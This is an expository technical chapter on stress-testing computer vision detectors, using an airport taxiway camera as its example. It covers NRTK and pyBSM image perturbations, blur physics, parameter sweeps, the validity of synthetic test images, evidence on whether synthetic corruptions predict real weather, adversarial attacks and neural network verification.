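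When software adds raindrops to video, the test result can depend heavily on whether the drops stay in place from frame to frame. Suppose the drops have a 20% chance of hiding a vehicle at any given position in the image. If the software scatters new drops over every frame, the chance that the vehicle is hidden in ten consecutive frames is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the drops stay in place and the vehicle barely moves in the image, the chance is close to 20%. Expected recall per frame is the same in both cases, but an alert that needs only one clear view in ten frames would fail about one time in five with fixed drops and almost never with new drops in each frame.

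### The Natural Robustness Toolkit

The *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* is a Python package that alters images to imitate operating conditions. Kitware, a US software company, publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The intended users include test engineers who, as Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) points out, have to verify a developer's claims without seeing the model or its training data. NRTK (2026) reached version 1.0 on April 30, 2026, and the current release is 1.1.0.

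NRTK consists mainly of perturbers, each of which takes an image and returns an altered one. It has perturbers for all seven families in the table, including five kinds of noise, three simple blurs, haze, water droplets, radial lens distortion and one that edits images with a generative model. Another perturber wraps Albumentations, so testers can run its sun flare in the same way as NRTK's own effects.

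According to NRTK's *HazePerturber*, the haze perturber follows a weathering model by the computer vision researcher Shree Nayar. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* lists the perturber's settings as an overall strength, a map of distances and a sky colour, and describes the result as an approximation without full atmospheric physics. If the tester supplies no map, the software gives every pixel the same distance, so the haze is equally thick everywhere. If the tester supplies no sky colour, the software uses the picture's average colour, which makes the haze dark in a dark scene. Over dark tarmac, that average might have a brightness of 90 instead of 200, and the tyre in the fog example would then rise to only 62 instead of 120.

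Testers can also chain perturbers, but the order matters. If they add noise with σ = 20 and then blur the image by averaging over five pixels, the noise falls to 20/√5, or about 9. Blurring first leaves the noise at 20 and is closer to a real camera, where motion smears the light before the electronics add noise. Even so, NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) warns that effects applied one after another may not match effects that occur together. The same page listed video support as still in development in February 2026.

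NRTK relies on a second package, the Python Based Sensor Model (pyBSM), for its optical effects. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed pyBSM, and Kitware maintains it. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* divides image formation into four parts: the scene, the atmosphere, the optics, and the sensor with its electronics. The tester describes the camera using values often found on its data sheet, such as focal length, aperture diameter, pixel spacing and exposure time, and describes the situation, including altitude, distance to the target, haze and wind. The software then calculates how that camera would have degraded the image.

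### How an optical transfer function describes blur

Mathematically, any picture is a sum of striped patterns, from very broad to very fine. Blur hardly affects broad stripes but turns fine ones into an even grey. For the symmetrical kinds of blur discussed here, the optical transfer function (OTF) gives the fraction of contrast that remains at each stripe width. A perfect camera would have an OTF of 1 at every width. The point-spread function, which describes the smudge that a single point of light leaves on the sensor, contains the same information, and the OTF is its Fourier transform.

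Optical transfer functions (OTFs) are convenient because they can be combined by multiplication. The software splits the picture into striped patterns, multiplies each pattern by the OTFs of the lens, the pixels and the motion, and adds the patterns back together.

Take a camera with pixels 3.45 micrometres wide, green light, and stripes that repeat every four pixels. The camera shakes during the exposure with a standard deviation of half a pixel. These are the fractions of contrast that survive at two lens settings:

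| Cause of blur | Aperture f/4 | Aperture f/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction at the lens opening | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Averaging of light across each pixel | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shaking | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All three together | 0.53 | 0.16 |

An f/16 aperture is a quarter as wide as an f/4 aperture, so light spreads out more as it passes through. The smaller aperture also lets in a sixteenth of the light, so the operator would have to accept a darker, noisier picture or expose for longer, which adds motion blur. Unlike a generic blur filter, a sensor model can show these trade-offs if the tester changes the exposure along with the aperture.

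Larger pixels average the light over a wider area and so lose more fine detail. NRTK's *Apply Optical Perturbations* shows this with an imaginary pixel 3 micrometres wide and 20 high, which blurs the image much more vertically than horizontally. The page also covers poor focus and atmospheric turbulence.

A person can't judge how much these alterations will affect a network by looking at the altered images. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) simulated different sensor designs for overhead images and found that network performance differed significantly from standard measures of image quality based on human vision.

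### Working through the jitter example

Kitware's introductory example simulates jitter, the rapid shaking of a camera during an exposure. The code sets the amplitude to 8e-6 in both directions and the image's ground distance to 0.03, both without units. NRTK's *JitterPerturber* defines the amplitude as a root-mean-square angle in radians, and NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* defines the ground distance in metres per pixel.

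An angle becomes a distance on the ground only once the range to the ground is known. For small angles,

blur in pixels = amplitude × range ÷ ground distance per pixel

The example doesn't state a range, but one of NRTK's sample scenarios puts the camera at 9,000 metres, looking straight down. At that range, the shaking moves the line of sight on the ground with a standard deviation of 9,000 × 0.000008 = 0.072 metres, or 0.072 ÷ 0.03 = 2.4 pixels. A point of light would spread into a smudge about 5.7 pixels (17 centimetres) across at half its peak brightness.

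Other assumptions about range give very different results. NRTK's *High-Frequency Vibration Simulation Module* uses the same 0.03 metres per pixel and an amplitude of 5e-4, which it calls medium.

| Amplitude (radians) | Blur at 100 m | Blur at 1,000 m | Blur at 9,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8e-6 | 0.03 pixels | 0.27 pixels | 2.4 pixels |
| 5e-4 | 1.7 pixels | 17 pixels | 150 pixels |

"Medium" jitter slightly softens a picture taken from a low-flying drone but would ruin one taken from 9,000 metres. Readers therefore learn very little about the test from a report that gives only the amplitude.

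The OTF for jitter is

H(u) = e^(−2π²s²u²)

where s is the amplitude in radians and u is the number of stripes per radian. The units cancel, as they should in an exponent. With a blur of 2.4 pixels, stripes that repeat every ten pixels keep 32% of their contrast. In its documentation for this function, pyBSM notes that the equation it is based on contains an error, because π should be squared. With a single π the same stripes would keep 70%. Nobody would find that mistake by checking units, since π has none.

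Checking units turns up a problem in pyBSM's example configuration for a drone camera 100 metres above the ground. Its jitter amplitude is 8e-3 radians, a thousand times the amplitude in Kitware's example. At 0.0146 metres per pixel, that produces a blur of 55 pixels. The documentation gives this amplitude as half a degree. A drone might well sway that much over a few seconds, but only movement during the 17-millisecond exposure blurs the picture.

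Two more values in that configuration do not fit their descriptions. The documentation labels the lens f/4, but a focal length of 24 millimetres and a diameter of 8.75 millimetres make it f/2.7. That diameter would be right for a 35-millimetre lens. The steady drift of the view as the drone flies is also wrong. At a speed of 15 metres per second and a distance of 100 metres, it should be 0.15 radians per second. The configuration has 0.0025, which is the angle covered in one exposure. pyBSM defines the setting as a rate per second, so the drift blurs the picture by 0.3 pixels instead of 17.

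The configuration is only meant as a starting point. But NRTK includes a preset for the same make of camera on low-flying drones, and people in a hurry tend to use presets without checking them. A tester should recalculate the blur in pixels by hand before running thousands of images through a preset.

### Finding the boundary with a parameter sweep

In a parameter sweep, the tester changes one setting in steps, keeps everything else the same and measures the model's performance at each step. NRTK automates this with "factories", which produce a series of perturbers with different settings. For example, NRTK's *Load Default pyBSM Parameters* steps a camera through seven distances from its target.

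A sweep can locate the boundary of acceptable performance if the tester has set a minimum score beforehand. Detector A for the taxiway camera had a recall of 0.90 at fog level 2 and 0.78 at level 3, so it fell below the required 0.80 somewhere between those levels. Suppose level 2 corresponds to a visibility of 1,200 metres and level 3, as before, to 800. The makers test the midpoint, 1,000 metres, and measure 0.85. They then halve the remaining gap twice, measuring 0.81 at 900 metres and 0.79 at 850. The boundary lies between 850 and 900 metres, so on this measure they could allow the system to operate at 900 metres instead of restricting it to 1,200.

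They would be wise to leave a margin. With 500 vehicles in the test images, chance alone could shift a recall of 0.80 by about 0.035 in either direction, which on this curve moves the boundary by almost 90 metres. The halving procedure also assumes that performance only gets worse as the fog thickens. If performance rises and falls instead, a tester who tries only a few points can miss a failure between them.

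Testers can also sweep two settings at once to catch combined effects, but this takes more work. Ten levels of fog and ten of jitter make 100 combinations, and the boundary becomes a line across a grid instead of a point.

### Published experiments with NRTK

The developers introduced NRTK in 2024 with demonstrations on satellite and drone images, varying camera properties such as focal length and aperture diameter. Their later tutorials include complete sweeps that anyone can rerun.

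NRTK's *Demonstrating Motion Jitter Perturbations* tests a small, pretrained YOLOv11 detector on one drone photograph. In the original picture, the detector found 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. The test then applied sideways jitter at 30 amplitudes, up to 5e-4 radians. Mean average precision fell rapidly as the jitter increased, and it fell more for small objects than for medium-sized ones. It also fell less for cars and people than for trucks and motorcycles, but the picture contained only one motorcycle, so this is weak evidence about motorcycles in general.

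The steps are poorly spaced. Each amplitude is about 2.3 times the one before, starting from almost zero, so 22 of the 30 are below a millionth of a radian. Even from 9,000 metres, these 22 would blur this picture by less than a third of a pixel. Most of the computation therefore went on images that had hardly changed, and few points cover the part of the curve where the score drops.

RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, ran the same detector on the same photograph with haze and water droplets. As they raised the haze strength from 0 to 2.7 in 30 evenly spaced steps, the score fell almost linearly and reached zero at about 2.5. At around 1.0, the detector already missed the small and background objects. The engineers concluded that operating above 1.5 would require mitigation or further training.

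The tutorial doesn't give a minimum score to justify setting the boundary at a strength of 1.5. If the detector's score fell in a straight line as the strength increased, it would be about 0.4 at that point, and a minimum of 0.8 would put the boundary at 0.5. The strength also has no unit, so somebody would have to convert it into metres of visibility before a pilot could use the limit. The tutorial says objects near the bottom of the frame are still detected because a distance map makes the fog thickest at the horizon, but the code it prints never passes such a map to the perturber. The haze was presumably uniform, so those objects may have been detected because they are larger.

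RichardWebster and Veenhuis tested 15 droplet counts from 0 to 275. The score fell again, but unevenly, because the effect depended on where the drops landed. When drops blurred the area around an object, the detector sometimes missed the object even though it was in full view. They used one random arrangement for each count and recommend repeating such tests with several.

Both tutorials treat the detector's boxes on the original photograph as the right answers, so that photograph scores 1.0 by construction. The scores for altered versions therefore measure how stable the detector's output is. A vehicle that the detector missed in clear air is left out of the calculation, and a false box on the original lowers the score if it disappears in haze. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say that a real evaluation needs a much more representative set of images than one photograph.

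Larger studies exist, but little of them is public. NRTK lists three from 2026: one on water droplets in maritime and aerial images, one on pyBSM's effects in overhead images, and one on generated changes to driving scenes. The droplet study used non-public data, and Kitware scheduled it for a restricted session of a naval workshop.

### Generic or sensor-based alterations

Generic alterations are quick to apply and need no information about the camera. Everyone can run the same ones, so researchers can compare dozens of models on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* took the same approach for satellite and aerial images, using a shared set of natural disturbances to test both classification and detection. Speed also matters on real vehicles, where the software has to keep up with the camera. *Real-World Perturbation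 Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* altered sensor data on real vehicles and found that some perturbations from the research literature were impractical there, but many with a strong effect on driving were feasible.

However, a generic severity level doesn't correspond to anything an engineer can measure. The makers of the taxiway camera can't use "blur, level 3" to decide whether the camera needs a better mounting. They can work this out with a sensor model, because its settings are physical quantities. If recall drops below the minimum at a blur of two pixels, they can convert that blur into an angle and compare it with vibration measurements from the aircraft's nose.

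That comparison depends on correct parameters, and the drone configuration shows how easily one can be wrong. pyBSM also treats the source image as ideal and can only make it worse, but real photographs already contain blur and noise. The widths of Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a 1-pixel blur to a source that already has one gives a total of about 1.4 pixels. To imitate a camera with a total blur of 1.5 pixels, the tester should add about 1.1 pixels to that source. Sharper source images, taken with a better camera than the one being imitated, reduce the problem.

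pyBSM also assumes that every pixel covers the same distance on the ground. That is reasonable for a satellite or a drone looking straight down. In the view from an aircraft's nose, a pixel at 300 metres covers ten times the width of a pixel at 30. For jitter this does no harm, because the blur depends only on the angle that each pixel covers, and any matching pair of range and ground distance gives the right result. Turbulence depends on the actual range, so no single setting is correct for the whole picture.

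For the taxiway camera, generic corruptions are enough to rule out weak detectors early on. Once the makers have chosen a camera and mounting, they should rerun the vibration and focus tests with the real parameters. For fog tests, the distance to each vehicle matters more than a model of the lens, because at 800 metres' visibility the fog itself removes most of the contrast.

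## When an altered image is a fair test

A test can mislead even when software places the right amount of fog in front of every vehicle. The makers of the taxiway camera want to use altered pictures to learn about real mist. This works only if they know the right answer for each picture, their camera could have produced the picture, and the detector reacts to it much as it would to real mist.

An altered image can have a known right answer and still be an unfair test because no camera would record the scene. If a tester mirrors a picture of a taxiway from left to right, the tester knows the right answer exactly because every bounding box moves to its mirrored position, but the lettering on the signs runs backwards. With a road picture and a steering model, the tester would also have to reverse the steering command, and the car would be on the wrong side of the road.

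If fog is added with equal thickness over near and far objects, the boxes stay correct and the picture may pass for a photograph at a glance. In the drone test, the detector trained on clear images scored much higher in evenly spread fog than in fog that had the same density setting but was thickest at the centre. The two scores can't both be good predictions for the same real fog, and nobody can tell from the pictures which is closer to the score the detector would get there.

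Very thick fog makes the right answer debatable. At a visibility of 200 metres, about 1% of the light from a van 300 metres away reaches the camera, and the contrast between its black tyre and white panel shrinks from 190 brightness levels to 2. The annotator's box still marks the van's position correctly, but the van is barely visible in the picture. Testers should leave such pictures out when comparing detectors, but they have to keep them when measuring how often the pilots would get no warning, because the aircraft can still hit the van.

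### Whether the right answer survives

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls a test image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the model uses. A valid image need not be realistic. A heavily edited image of a dog may look absurd and still be recognisable as a dog. Riccio and Tonella ran five open-source programs that generate images that a classifier mislabels, and asked 220 people to label the results. Each program started from images with a known label, such as the digit 5, and treated that label as still correct after its changes.

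The assumption that an altered image keeps its original label often failed. For photographed house numbers, people could still read a digit in 81% of the generated images, but only 38% of those showed the original digit. One of the programs, Sinvad, made convincing house numbers from images of fives, but 91% of them were no longer fives. A classifier that read such an image as a 1 may well have been right, but the program still counted an error.

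### People set the limits

Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) describe in *PerturbationDrive* how they limited the strength of alterations in their open tool for testing driver-assistance systems. Three assessors independently increased the strength of each alteration until they could no longer tell with confidence what a driver should do. The developers set the maximum just below the point on which the assessors agreed, and divided the range into five equal steps. They also dropped alterations that ruin the scene, such as vertical flips, from the default set.

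For moving effects such as falling snow, PerturbationDrive overlays a video clip on the camera image, with levels ranging from 20% to 100% opacity. Lowering the opacity makes the flakes fainter, but a lighter snowfall would have fewer flakes. The middle levels may therefore not correspond to any real weather.

Three assessors are few, and their limit depends on the task. A driver may be able to follow a road in fog that hides a pedestrian 100 metres away. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,000 people judged whether pictures altered in eight ways showed a car. The researchers turned the range that people tolerated into requirements that software can check. For frost, for example, the share of images whose labels a model preserves must not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.91 on their scale. *Assessing Visually-Continuous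 Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to 14 corruptions, each covering the whole range from an untouched picture to complete distortion. It found a wider gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

The makers of the taxiway camera already have a maximum fog severity, because their operational design domain ends at a visibility of 800 metres. They need people only to check whether an annotator can still find a distant van in the simulated picture at that setting. If the annotator can't, but people looking at real photographs taken when visibility was 800 metres can, the simulated fog is too severe.

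### Software that checks the images

Inspecting thousands of pictures by eye is tedious, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Some programs measure how much an altered picture differs from its original and reject it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Others use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so the software treats a large rebuilding error as a sign that the picture is invalid.

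Riccio and Tonella compared two autoencoder-based validators with their human assessors and found 78% agreement. But both validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers that the program DeepJanus generated, although people recognised 61% of them. They also accepted every object photograph that Sinvad generated, although people accepted only 60%. An autoencoder can evidently accept an image with familiar textures even when the picture as a whole makes no sense.

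*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes HiL-TV, an open tool that combines 13 measures of image similarity. People first label some pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid. A small classifier learns to predict those labels from each pair's 13 scores, then judges the remaining pairs. HiL-TV accepts a judgement only if the classifier's confidence reaches a set level, such as 0.95. When no more pairs reach that level, a person labels a small random batch of the rest and the classifier trains again. This repeats until every pair has a label.

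Their industrial test shows why such checks matter. SmartInside AI, a company that inspects power lines, wanted to adapt 847 photographs from South Korea to Canadian weather. It used InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions, to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths each. Two people labelled the results, and the company's experts then checked whether, for instance, a cracked insulator was still cracked. Of the 6,493 pairs on which the two labellers agreed, only 54.2% were valid. One invalid snow scene was a complete white-out, and another had snowflakes that made no sense in the picture.

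A test on such a mixture could be badly wrong. If a detector found 90% of objects in the valid pictures and 40% in the invalid ones, the combined recall would be 67%, and the engineers might spend months fixing a weakness that hardly exists.

HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy on the power-line pictures when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. Both accuracy figures include the pairs that people labelled, which the experiment counted as correct, so all the errors were among the pairs that the software labelled alone. It got about one in 20 of those wrong when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and one in 57 when they labelled 43%. The tool saved far less work on a public set of pictures 32 pixels square, where people had to label 82.1% of the pairs for it to reach 99% accuracy.

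The usefulness of each measure also varied between sets of pictures. The best measure had a correlation of 0.78 with validity on the power-line pictures, but none exceeded 0.28 on the tiny ones. The makers of the taxiway camera would therefore have to label some of their own pictures before they could trust such a tool.

### Editing one feature at a time

Simple pixel formulas can add haze, but they can't easily turn a dry taxiway into a wet one that reflects lights and vehicles. A generative model can attempt this from a written instruction. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) presents SeFaR, a test method built around such a model. The method starts from a requirement that pairs a condition on the scene with a rule for the output. In one example, the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane.

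1. The tester collects pictures that meet the condition and on which the model already obeys the rule.
2. The tester lists features that should make no difference, from broad to specific. The vehicle in front, for instance, has a type and a colour, and the type may be a truck, a bus or a sedan.
3. An image editor changes one feature, starting with the broadest, under instructions to leave everything else alone.
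4. The model under test runs on the edited pictures, and SeFaR keeps those on which it breaks the rule.
5. A second model, which can describe pictures in words, compares each failing picture with its original. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and uses the most common differences as the features for the next round.

The researchers tried this on a driving model from a simulator, an obstacle detector for an experimental NASA rover and a model that finds big rocks in pictures from Mars. For each feature, they edited 100 pictures ten times. The driving model wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green, compared with 11.3% when it was changed to blue and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. SeFaR also identified teal, a colour nobody had listed, as a problem. A simulated dust storm made the Mars model miss big rocks in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and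 sun glare caused no failures. On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure.

Those failures count only if the edited pictures still meet the condition. Automatic checks found that 93.4% did. The rate was lowest, at 71.4%, for changes to tree density, but the researchers looked at samples and concluded that the checks had been too strict. They did not measure how realistic the edited pictures were.

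The results for edited backgrounds need particular care. These are the shares of tests that the driving model passed when the editor could change the whole background:

| Scene | The model must | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead | not accelerate | 100% |
| Red or yellow light | slow down | 100% |
| Green light, no vehicle close ahead | accelerate | 36.3% |
| Car in the rightmost lane | not steer right | 100% |
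| Car in the leftmost lane | not steer left | 9.7% |
| Vehicle close on the left | not steer left | 14.4% |
| Vehicle close on the right | not steer right | 100% |

A model that responded to most edited backgrounds by slowing down and steering slightly left would produce this pattern. The table may therefore show a single reaction rather than four strengths and three weaknesses. The model may have learned to rely on the background, which would be a real fault. Or it may be reacting to traces of the editor, which may have given the pictures a different texture from the simulator pictures the model was trained on. Testers could find out by having the editor redraw the pictures without any visible change. If the model still failed, the editor would be the cause.

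### Generating whole scenes from a requirement

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) generate new pictures instead of editing existing ones. They tag training pictures with phrases such as "within 10 meters", select those that meet a requirement's condition, and use them to adapt a general image generator called Flux. They then prompt the generator with the condition and check the tested model's output against the requirement. Across 19 requirements, 91.9% of the generated pictures met the condition according to automatic checks, but the figure was 82.3% for driving scenes.

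The green-light requirement shows how such a test can go wrong. The driving model failed to accelerate in 11.3% of the generated scenes. The researchers looked at 30 of these failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the model had been right not to accelerate. The generator had trained on pictures of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and had apparently not learned to judge the distance. After the researchers removed those pictures and adapted the generator again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that scene also broke the requirement's condition.

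Mozumder and colleagues report that false positives stayed below 11.5% of all tests for every requirement. For the green light, however, false positives made up 11.3% of the tests but all of the examined failures. In the red-light test, the pictures met the condition, but the light was often so far down the road that a driver wouldn't need to brake yet. The requirement should have specified a distance.

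For testing the taxiway camera, editing existing pictures works better than generating new ones. If the system detects a vehicle in the original picture but misses it in the edited one, the makers can attribute the miss to the edit. They can also reuse the original bounding boxes if no vehicle has moved. A generated picture could show a scene they had never filmed, such as a fire truck on a wet taxiway, but someone would have to draw the bounding box, and the distance to the truck would be unknown.

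Editors can change more than they are instructed to, though. An editor that wets the tarmac may also erase a van eight pixels high, and the test would then record a miss for a van that is no longer in the picture. It might also redraw the van more sharply and hide a real weakness. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) started with 7,083 pictures and removed edited versions in which the model had hallucinated. This left only 42% of the edited versions for fog, 49% for rain, 54% for snow and 58% for night. SmartInside AI used the same editor, and newer ones probably do better. The makers of the taxiway camera can check for unwanted changes by having annotators draw new boxes on a sample of edited pictures without seeing the originals.

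Another remedy is to keep a generator's output close to the typical pictures it learned from. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised people's acceptance of generated digits from 44% to 80%, though the 44% is based on only 25 pictures. The restriction probably also removes some of the unusual pictures that testers most want.

### Whether the results carry over to real conditions

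An altered image can pass every check described so far and still poorly predict the model's behaviour in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses synthetic rain and snow that stay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on selected appearance statistics. *CrowdCC* acknowledges that this does not show that the models would rank the same way in real weather.

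Even the appearance of real conditions is hard to match. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) reports distances between sets of images, where a lower number means the sets look more alike. One set of unaltered building-site photographs was 222.3 from images of real rain on roads. Adding light synthetic rain reduced the distance to 208.2, while heavy synthetic rain increased it to 225.6. Most of the distance presumably comes from the difference between building sites and roads, so these numbers are a weak test of how realistic the synthetic rain is.

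The best-known evidence against transfer dates from 2020. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Accurate models tend to do better on every kind of picture, so the researchers removed that advantage:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed pictures − accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy alone

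If models with an ordinary accuracy of 80% usually score 68% on a new set of pictures, one that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness for synthetic corruptions and for ImageNetV2, a set of new, unaltered photographs. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

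None of their natural test sets consisted of fog or rain pictures. They also found that some corruptions, such as blur, predicted natural robustness better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also reports that the choice of corruptions matters a great deal.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the comparison with real weather. They took segmentation models trained on street scenes and tested them on the 15 common corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of real driving pictures in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These are the correlations between the models' scores:

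| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The low value for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The synthetic fog is a random cloud pattern that doesn't vary with distance, which may be why pictures of frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A fog simulation with correct distances might predict it better, but this experiment didn't include one.

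Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. But they compared raw scores, so part of the 0.759 probably reflects better models' general advantage, which Taori and colleagues had removed. Both results can be right. Raw scores are suitable for choosing the best of several detectors, while effective robustness is more relevant to whether a training method, such as training on artificial fog, will help in real fog.

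Even a perfect correlation would not establish whether the taxiway camera meets its makers' requirement. Three detectors could have recalls of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in simulated fog, and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in real fog. The correlation would be exactly 1, and all three would reach the required 0.80 in the simulation, but none would reach it in real fog.

Critics can fairly object that synthetic tests transfer poorly to real conditions, and the evidence of transfer is especially weak for fog, which matters most to the taxiway camera. But real pictures have serious limits too. Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real fog pictures, contains only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If each showed one vehicle, chance alone could shift a recall of 0.80 by about 0.08 in either direction. Real pictures also rarely show the same scene with and without fog. *Beyond Clear Skies*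 (2026) compared synthetic bad weather with identical scenes in clear conditions, so it could attribute the difference in results to the weather. Its drone detectors mostly missed drones instead of reporting false ones, so engineers collecting real footage can look for missed objects first.

Taori and colleagues themselves call synthetic changes a good starting point, because testers can define them precisely and apply them to any picture. In simulated fog, the taxiway camera's recall fell below the acceptable level somewhere between 900 and 850 metres' visibility. The makers can now film vehicles in real mist at about that visibility, which is much less work than filming at every level. If they film 500 vehicles at 900 metres and measure a recall of 0.72 instead of the simulated 0.81, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and they should raise the visibility limit. If the simulation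 had shown no weakness, they would still have to film in real mist before relying on the camera in those conditions.

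## Searching for and ruling out the worst case

A fog sweep tests only the severity levels the tester chose, and footage of real mist is limited to conditions on the days of filming. Some other small change to the same images could still make the detector miss a vehicle, so engineers also ask how far an image can change before the model makes an error.

They can approach this from two sides. Let r be the size of the smallest change to an image that causes an error. An attack is a search for a harmful change, and if it finds one of size a, r can't be larger than a. If a proof shows that no change up to size p causes an error, r must be larger than p:

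p < r ≤ a

Suppose an attack makes the taxiway camera's detector miss a tug by changing each pixel by at most 6 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and a proof shows that the detector still finds the tug under every change of up to 2 steps. Nobody then knows whether a change of 3, 4 or 5 steps could make the detector miss it. A better attack might succeed with fewer than 6 steps, or a better proof might cover more than 2.

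### How an attack searches

Training software uses calculus to work out how to adjust each of a network's parameters to reduce its errors. An attacker uses the same calculus to work out how to adjust each pixel of an image to increase those errors. The result, one slope per pixel, is called the gradient. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-based attack, the software moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the allowed size, recalculates the gradient and repeats. It usually runs this whole process from several random starting points.

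Tiny changes can add up because an image has so many pixels. The Airbus taxiing classifier takes 32 × 32 images, which have 1,024 pixels each. If a one-step change to any pixel can lower the correct label's score by 0.002, changing every pixel in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 2. Random one-step changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by 0.002 × √1,024, or about 0.06. A model can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under an attack too faint to see.

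Query-based attacks work without the gradient. The software changes part of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change if the model's score for the right answer drops. This can take thousands of runs per image, but it works on a model that a supplier delivers as a sealed program.

Open libraries save testers from programming these methods themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, has the widest range of attacks, including printed patterns and attacks on object detectors. Foolbox, from researchers in Tübingen, concentrates on finding the smallest change that works, the a in the formula. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, three gradient-based and one query-based. It has no settings to tune, so different teams can compare their results directly, which is harder when each team configures its own attacks.

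### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model would appear perfectly robust in the test, although a query-based attack might defeat it in minutes.

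Researchers have often made this kind of mistake with their own models. When Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, the accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

Testers can check an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change an image. If it can change every pixel value by up to 255, it can turn any picture into any other, so it should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. Testers should also use more than one type of attack and confirm that adding iterations and starting points no longer changes the result.

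Even a careful search can miss a counterexample, which is an allowed input that makes the model err. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems. Its designers built a counterexample into every problem and made some of them hard for PGD to find. The competition also included SobolBox, a tool that searches for the extremes of a network's output and reports that the network is safe if those extremes are acceptable. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, 55 of SobolBox's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, more than for all the other tools combined.

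### Printed patterns

An attacker who can't get into the camera's software can still put something in the camera's view. Researchers have printed patches that hide the person carrying them from a detector, and stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign. To design a patch, the attacker runs a gradient search over its colours and averages the result over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, so that it works from more than one viewpoint.

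A limit on the change per pixel does not cover patches, because a patch changes a few pixels by any amount. For example, a proof that allows every pixel to change by 2 steps does not cover a printed panel on the side of a baggage tug that fills 20 by 20 pixels of the image. Airports control who can reach their vehicles, so deliberate patches are probably a small risk for the taxiway camera. Advertising and bold paintwork are more common, and a patch attack can show the makers how much a pattern on a vehicle could affect the system.

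### How a proof works

A proof has to cover every allowed image, and there are too many to test one by one. If each of 1,024 pixels can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, the number of possible images has 1,260 digits. Formal verification instead works out which outputs the network can produce across all of them at once.

In a network small enough to check by hand, the image has two pixels, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, and each may change by up to 1. The network has two hidden neurons and one score:

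h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network reports a vehicle if s is above 5. For the original image, s is 9 − 1 = 8. The property to prove is that s stays above 5 for every allowed pair of pixel values.

The fastest method is to push intervals through the network. x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 3 and 5, so their sum lies between 7 and 11 and their difference between −1 and 3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 3. The lowest possible score is then 7 − 3 = 4, which is below 5, so the proof fails. However, no image has a score of 4, because h₁ is 7 only if x₁ is 4, and h₂ is 3 only if x₁ is 6. Intervals lose the information that both neurons depend on the same pixels, and in a deep network this loss grows with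 every layer.

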